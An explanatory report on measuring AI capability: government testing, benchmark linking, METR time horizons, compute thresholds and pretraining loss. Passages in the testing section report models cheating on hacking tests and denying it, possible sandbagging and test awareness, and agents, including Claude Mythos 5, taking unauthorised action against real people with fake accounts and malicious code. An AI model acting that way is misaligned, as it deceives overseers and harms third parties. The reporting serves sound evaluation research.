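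In China, developers of generative AI services for the public must register with the Cyberspace Administration, and the tests they submit mostly cover content that the state forbids. Other Chinese organisations study dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, Beijing-based Concordia AI launched a public platform that compares Chinese and foreign models on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. To assess what Chinese models can do, analysts can use such independent work, foreign tests of downloadable models and developers' claims, but they get little information from the Chinese state.

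### What weakens a government test

Elicitation means using tools, prompts or extra training to draw out a model's full ability during a test. Testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. To measure the effect, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave to one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of practice hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed only about 13% as much text as the ordinary setup to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker could get the same result much more cheaply.

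The institute says it may be underestimating the most that models can do, because it often can't give them extra training, limits the computing power they can use on each task, and doesn't always build special tools for them. A hostile government that had stolen a model's weights would face none of these limits, though cost might still constrain it. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, since a model that fails to break into a simulated network might still succeed with a better-equipped tester.

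Cheating can inflate a score. The UK institute checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tests and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If a model finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut and nobody checks how, the testers will record a skill it may not have.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. The institute found a few cases of this when it searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, but the search relied on models writing down their reasoning. The same search would be less reassuring today, because a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without showing its working might also be able to underperform deliberately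 without leaving a trace.

An accident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret test awareness. The institute had given models access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see how they would perform with an attacker's tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at one hacking challenge. In 10 of them, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

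Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. Testers may also give good behaviour too much weight. Newer models did better in the tests that followed, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test.

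The accident also interrupted data collection, because the institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. These precautions were sensible, but they make results harder to compare. A model tested in November, for example, may do worse than a similar model did on the same test in June because it had less access to the internet.

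Testers are also short of time. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some say that they now get far less time to study a model before its release, and that the cost of the computing power they need is rising sharply. Under the American order, the government has at most 30 days. Two weeks of work on elicitation, like the UK institute's, would take nearly half of that and leave little time to repeat tests or investigate strange results.

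Most government tests begin when a company is preparing to release a model, which its staff may already have been using for months. The UK institute warned in October 2026 that risks were emerging earlier, during development. That July, for example, OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during the company's own safety tests. A government that looks only at models close to release will miss such events unless the company reports them, and its record of frontier capabilities will lag behind what companies already have.

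### Should governments publish the results?

Some details of a test are worth keeping secret. Describing a task that involves making a pathogen could help someone make one, and published test questions can end up in models' training data. The UK institute withholds the details of its riskiest tests. Secrecy may also make companies more willing to share unreleased models, as Ajeya Cotra acknowledged while arguing for publication. It also has a military purpose, because a government that publishes exactly how well each model can hack shows its rivals which one is most worth stealing.

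These arguments are weaker for overall scores. Companies advertise their models' abilities at release, so an official score for a released model usually gives a foreign intelligence service little that it couldn't learn from the company or by using the model. An unreleased model's score is more sensitive, but a government could delay publication until release, or report a trend without naming the models, as the UK institute did in its first Trends Report. That makes a blanket ban on capability reports hard to justify, although officials may have reasons they haven't made public.

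Publication also lets other people find mistakes. In June 2026, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also accepts that foreign governments might steal American technology, and wants the NSA and CAISI to work together.

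The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check classified tests without publishing them. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and staff who work with the relevant agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. These centres could assess the standards, while the government would keep the final decision on each model. Their review would help catch technical errors, but the public would still have to trust a judgement it couldn't examine.

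In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5. Officials feared that users could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Ramkumar called it the first known case of the US government telling a leading AI company that its model wasn't safe for the public, and said that few specifics were available. Without them, outside researchers could not tell whether Fable 5 was unusually easy to misuse or had the kind of weakness that British testers had found in every model they tried.

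## How are test scores turned into a trend line?

A single benchmark seldom provides a trend for long before models score near the maximum. In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, launched Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath test. The best model at the time solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

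### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is uninformative if it is far too hard or far too easy for the models being tested. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable than GPT. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A chart of the best score over time therefore tends to be S-shaped, with a steep stretch between two flat ones. The flat stretches come from the limits of the test, and models may be improving just as fast there as in the steep one.

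Scores are also hard to interpret near the ends of the scale. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25%, and a model that answers every question correctly can score below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. When two models score 96% and 97%, the difference may reflect a real gap in ability or a couple of wrong answers in the key.

Contamination raises scores without raising ability. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's questions on its own, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the benchmark from its training data. It will score about 46%. The bigger worry for a trend is that exposure grows with time. A model trained two years after a test's publication has had far more chances to encounter the questions than one trained two months after, so contamination tends to make the line too steep.

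Keeping the questions private helps, but developers can fit a model to a test without seeing any leaked questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that they may run benchmarks regularly during development to track a model's performance. A team that keeps whichever training changes raise the score will gradually produce a model that is better at that test than at other similar tasks.

New tests solve both problems for a while, but they break the series of scores. Measuring the progress between 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one requires putting both on the same scale. Epoch AI links benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people.

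### Linking benchmarks with item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods, familiar from standardised exams, that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope a, called discrimination, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model two units above it 88% of the time. With a slope of 2, a model only one unit above it succeeds 88% of the time.

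Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to whole benchmarks, using the average score in place of the chance of a correct answer. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

An invented example shows how the linking works. Benchmark A is the reference, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and benchmark B is newer and harder.

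| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 88% | 3 |

The scores on A give X an ability of 1 and Y an ability of 2. Y gets 50% on B, so B's difficulty must be 2. X's ability is one unit below that difficulty and X gets 12% on B, which fits a slope of 2, since σ(2 × (1 − 2)) = σ(−2) ≈ 12%. Z has taken only B and got 88%, so 2 × (θ − 2) = 2 and its ability θ is 3. The formula predicts that Z would score about 95% on A.

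Estimating Z's ability this way requires both X and Y to have taken both tests. If only X had, analysts couldn't tell whether B had a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2 or a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1, because both would fit the 12% score. Z's ability could then be either 3 or 5.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program adjusts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

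Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses different reference points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the paper's original units, the ability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the public index, so the trend is roughly 13 index points a year.

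That is large compared with the uncertainty in a recent model's score, but the gaps between rival models often aren't. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158, and GPT-5.2 at 152, with an interval from 149 to 157, so their order could easily be the reverse. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a far wider interval, from 115 to 133. The index is therefore better for showing change over two years than for ranking models released in the same season.

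A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Several Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. An official worried about AI-written malware would learn more from the coding scores than from the index.

Some choices behind the index are arbitrary. For example, Epoch AI could roughly double a benchmark's influence by splitting it into two similar halves, without adding any questions. Ho and colleagues also think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The scale is therefore least certain near the frontier, where most people want to use it.

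The strongest models may also be missing. Anthropic has an index of this type that includes unreleased models, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

### Measuring tasks in human time

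An ability score of 2.65 means little to a minister, but "a task that takes an engineer two hours" is easy to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon for this reason.

METR first times people doing the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, describes the procedure for 228 tasks, most of them in software. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

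Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't count, so a 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which a model may finish in minutes.

METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's human time. The number α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time used as the measure of difficulty. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is H = 2^(α/β).

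A model with a 12-hour horizon and an illustrative β of 0.6 has about a 65% chance of success on six-hour tasks and 35% on 24-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is ln(4)/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings below 12 hours, which is about 2 hours 25 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights this gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's results. A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try a hundred targets, but it is too low for a hospital that wants to automate its records.

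A model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours tends to solve some 12-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, so running it again helps less than the 50% suggests. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, compared with 83% in METR's data.

In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's inventors, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that.

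### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, its length after t months is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is today's horizon and D is the doubling time in months. Rearranged, the time needed to reach a horizon H is t = D × log₂(H/H₀).

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings. That is about 27 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months, or about 13 if the doubling time is 3.5 months. Counting from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, gives dates of around May 2028 and March 2027.

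The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66.

| Starting horizon | Months to 167 hours if D = 7 | Months to 167 hours if D = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 35 | 17 |
| 12 hours | 27 | 13 |
| 66 hours | 9 | 5 |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success. Requiring 80% would add 2.3 doublings with the β used above, or 16 months at the slower pace and eight months at the faster one. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, but by March Cotra thought that was much too low.

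Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the dates above by about eight months at the slower pace or four at the faster one.

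An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If so, they would have finished sooner than a typical engineer, so the hard tasks would look too short and METR would be understating how fast the horizon has grown.

### When the tasks became too short

By early 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks in METR's original set. Most of those tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. The larger set cut the upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) also reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

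The improvement didn't last. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. Without them, a curve with a much longer horizon fits the results almost as well, which is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

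In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR made its last update to the old chart in May, with Claude Mythos. The series already had gaps because METR has limited staff and, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, sometimes measures models late or skips them.

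Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Twenty 100-hour tasks, attempted four times each, would take 8,000 hours of expert labour, or four working years. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' results, so that each new benchmark wouldn't need its own human study. This would be far cheaper, but it would assume that the link between difficulty and human time holds for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on, which it may not.

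METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so the extended line relies more on guesswork than the original did.

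Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A computer can't easily check such work, so developers find it harder to train models on it, and testers need people to mark the results. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore poor evidence of how well models would do jobs that consist largely of deciding what is worth doing.

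Some analysts instead infer horizons from ECI scores. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures rise together. They fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). On that line, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, so the trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months.

Horizons inferred this way look far too long for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would delay a forecast by about a year and a half even at the faster pace. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations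 implied, so the gap was widening.

Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which probably explains much of it. METR's software tasks come with written instructions and an automatic scorer, and a half-formed research assignment has neither. Some of the gap may also come from extrapolating the relationship between ECI scores and horizons beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Officials shouldn't expect several weeks of unsupervised work from a model just because its inferred horizon is several weeks.

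### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Whether to use a doubling time of seven months or 3.5 months depends on whether progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line with a bend in April 2024 fitted the ECI data best. At the bend, the rate of improvement in ability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, making it 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024.

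Noise can make a trend line appear to bend. To see how often this happens, Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data. When the simulated models started improving twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations where none had happened. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration when one had happened as when none had. Such a report would therefore be weak evidence on its own, enough to justify a closer look but little more.

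Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more demanding test. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line, the second had separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and all other models, and the third was a straight line that could bend once. The other five curved steadily upwards, from a line with a small logarithmic term, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

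A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it used expanding-window validation. It first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models, then added the next result and repeated the process to the end of the series. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months following each fit.

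A chart of model releases can seem to show faster progress if companies start releasing models more often. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the data arranged in four ways, including one with a value for every day, and reached the same broad conclusions.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test provides much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does for any particular rate.

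Treating reasoning models as a separate category also relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, so nobody forecasting that June could have drawn a separate line for them. The bend in the ECI came in April 2024, several months too early for reasoning models to explain it neatly. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

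WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted it best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. An analyst can reasonably use the shorter doubling time for hacking tasks with a clear goal, but has much less reason to use it for persuasion or military planning.

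### Do the units mean anything?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, and we would need to know the size of these differences to call progress "exponential" or "accelerating".

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on which scale the analyst plots. For example, three hypothetical models, X, Y and Z, have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Their odds of success on benchmark A are about 2.7, 7.4 and 20 to 1, so on that scale the step from Y to Z is nearly three times the step from X to Y. Both scales put the models in the same order and predict exactly the same test scores.

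The ECI and the time horizon are closely correlated, but they overlap in ways that weaken the case for a speed-up in 2024. Both use the logistic curve, test many of the same models, and rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. If the logistic curve stretches part of the scale, it may stretch both measures in the same place. Their correlation would then be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

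Defenders of these measures can reply that nobody built the trend into them, because neither Ho and colleagues nor METR use release dates when estimating a model's ability. They found the straight lines in the data. This rules out one possible artefact, but it doesn't show that the units are equal.

Epoch AI built the WeirdML index with the same type of formula and found no acceleration, so the formula doesn't produce acceleration automatically. A smooth change of scale can also turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. If progress abruptly doubled in speed one month, it would do so on every smooth scale. However, Epoch AI's data don't clearly distinguish a sharp corner from a gradual curve, which a change of scale could explain.

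METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine the relationship, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's version was also better than METR's at predicting results on tasks that weren't used to fit it, by all 12 measures they tried.

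The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and barely changes the estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their own estimates of ability match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996) once both are on the same scale. METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability on software tasks, although its labels in minutes and hours are slightly wrong for part of its range. It may be less reliable for longer tasks, because the increase in difficulty from 30 hours to 300 may not equal the increase from 3 hours to 30. The link between difficulty and human time is even weaker in other fields. For example, METR found little relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

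Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading a time horizon alongside a chart of each model's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes, four hours and 16 hours. An official can then see that the best model's success rate on four-hour tasks has risen from, say, 30% to 70%, without deciding whether that counts as one unit of progress or two. Saturation is still a problem, because the line for four-hour tasks will flatten near 100%, and the chart will then need a line for longer tasks.

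## What do training compute and pretraining loss reveal?

Anyone who knows a developer's plan for a training run can work out roughly how many operations it will involve before there is a model to test, because the developer has to reserve the chips in advance. That made training compute the first indicator of AI capability that governments wrote into law. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU had by then adopted a threshold of 10^25 in its AI Act, and California later used 10^26 in SB 53.

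### How the law counts operations

Developers can count operations from the hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. If 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% utilisation for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), they perform about 10^26 operations.

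The design method uses the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens in the training text, D. (A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as a unit.)

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This total is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

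The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring the heaviest duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address.

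SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law counts the computing a finished model uses to answer its users, although a model that uses more computing per answer often does better.

### More capability from less computing

By the end of 2026, a model could advance the frontier without a training run of 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that, in many cases far less (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). His figure is for a single training run, so some of these models might still cross California's threshold once later training is added.

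In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models were usually too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Ho and colleagues, whose work underlies the ECI, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and the compute required would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. If the true rate were only threefold, reaching the threshold would take a little over two years.

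A fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time. Inefficient developers also reach it with less capable models than skilled developers do, because skilled developers need fewer operations for the same result. Very large training runs still merit officials' attention, but a company that hasn't reported one may be just as close to the frontier.

### Calculating pretraining loss

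Pretraining loss falls whether a developer uses more chips or better methods, so it reflects some progress that a count of operations misses. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers it a much better guide than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Developers usually report the loss as log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens, it is

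L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token of the actual text, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the second, and so on, each given the preceding text. Perplexity is e^L.

The sentence "I really like chocolate", an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), shows how log-perplexity is calculated. Suppose a model is given "I" and assigns "really" a probability of 20%, then assigns "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.5. The perplexity is about 4.6, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A better model might give "chocolate" 40%, which would lower the log-perplexity to about 1.1.

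Computer code is more predictable than conversation. On a sample of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the models gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, so a drop of a few hundredths in log-perplexity is a noticeable improvement.

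### OpenAI's 13 models

AI companies rarely publish their pretraining loss, because it shows competitors how much progress they have made. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, decided in November that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of the company's own code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

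In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the trend in log-perplexity with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and about 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of roughly four to ten times.

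Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend line. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.69 in about five months at the recent rate, but in more than three years at the earlier rate.

The first line also hides how unevenly loss fell. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for years. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

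### Why loss fell faster in 2026

More chips alone would not normally produce such a bend. Under standard scaling laws, loss falls towards a floor, and each equal reduction requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the line should flatten.

One explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do more of it. Developers would then find better training methods more often, and loss would keep falling steeply as long as the faster pace lasted.

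Another possible explanation is a backlog of pretraining improvements. Raschka recalls that reinforcement learning took up most of the field's attention in 2025, and OpenAI may have kept improving its pretraining methods without using them in a new base model. If it then put several years' worth of improvements into a few releases, the loss would drop quickly even though researchers weren't making discoveries any faster.

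GPT-4.5 provides some support for the backlog explanation. Its loss in February 2025 was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. So OpenAI could reach that level a year earlier by making the model larger, and the flat stretch partly reflects which models it chose to build. The improvement from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in late 2026 averages about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's earlier rate, but about a quarter of its recent one.

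Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, offers a partial check. If better research tools had sped up pretraining everywhere, Anthropic's loss should have fallen faster too. Techkoll reports METR's view that this seems to have happened in 2026, though less clearly than at OpenAI, and that part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat years, since Anthropic's loss had kept falling. Better tools and the earlier flat years probably both contributed to OpenAI's bend. Much of the bend's size comes from those flat years, so an analyst who took the factor of seven as the speed-up of AI research would overstate it.

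The measurements could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact, and that code is poor test text because recent models train on more of it. A model can get better at predicting code without getting better at much else. Mowshowitz doubts the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text.

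A test of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seems to weaken the objection about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the models' log-perplexity on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mix, and the three sets of results were strongly correlated. OpenAI's models may still differ, particularly if the company has trained them on more of its own code.

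### A break in the loss but not in the capability indices

The faster fall in loss didn't show up in overall capability. Neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, started rising faster in early 2026. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the ECI method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, so nine months without an acceleration is fairly good evidence that the overall pace had not doubled.

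On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem step by step. Improvements in using extra tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and neither index limits how many tokens a model can use. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

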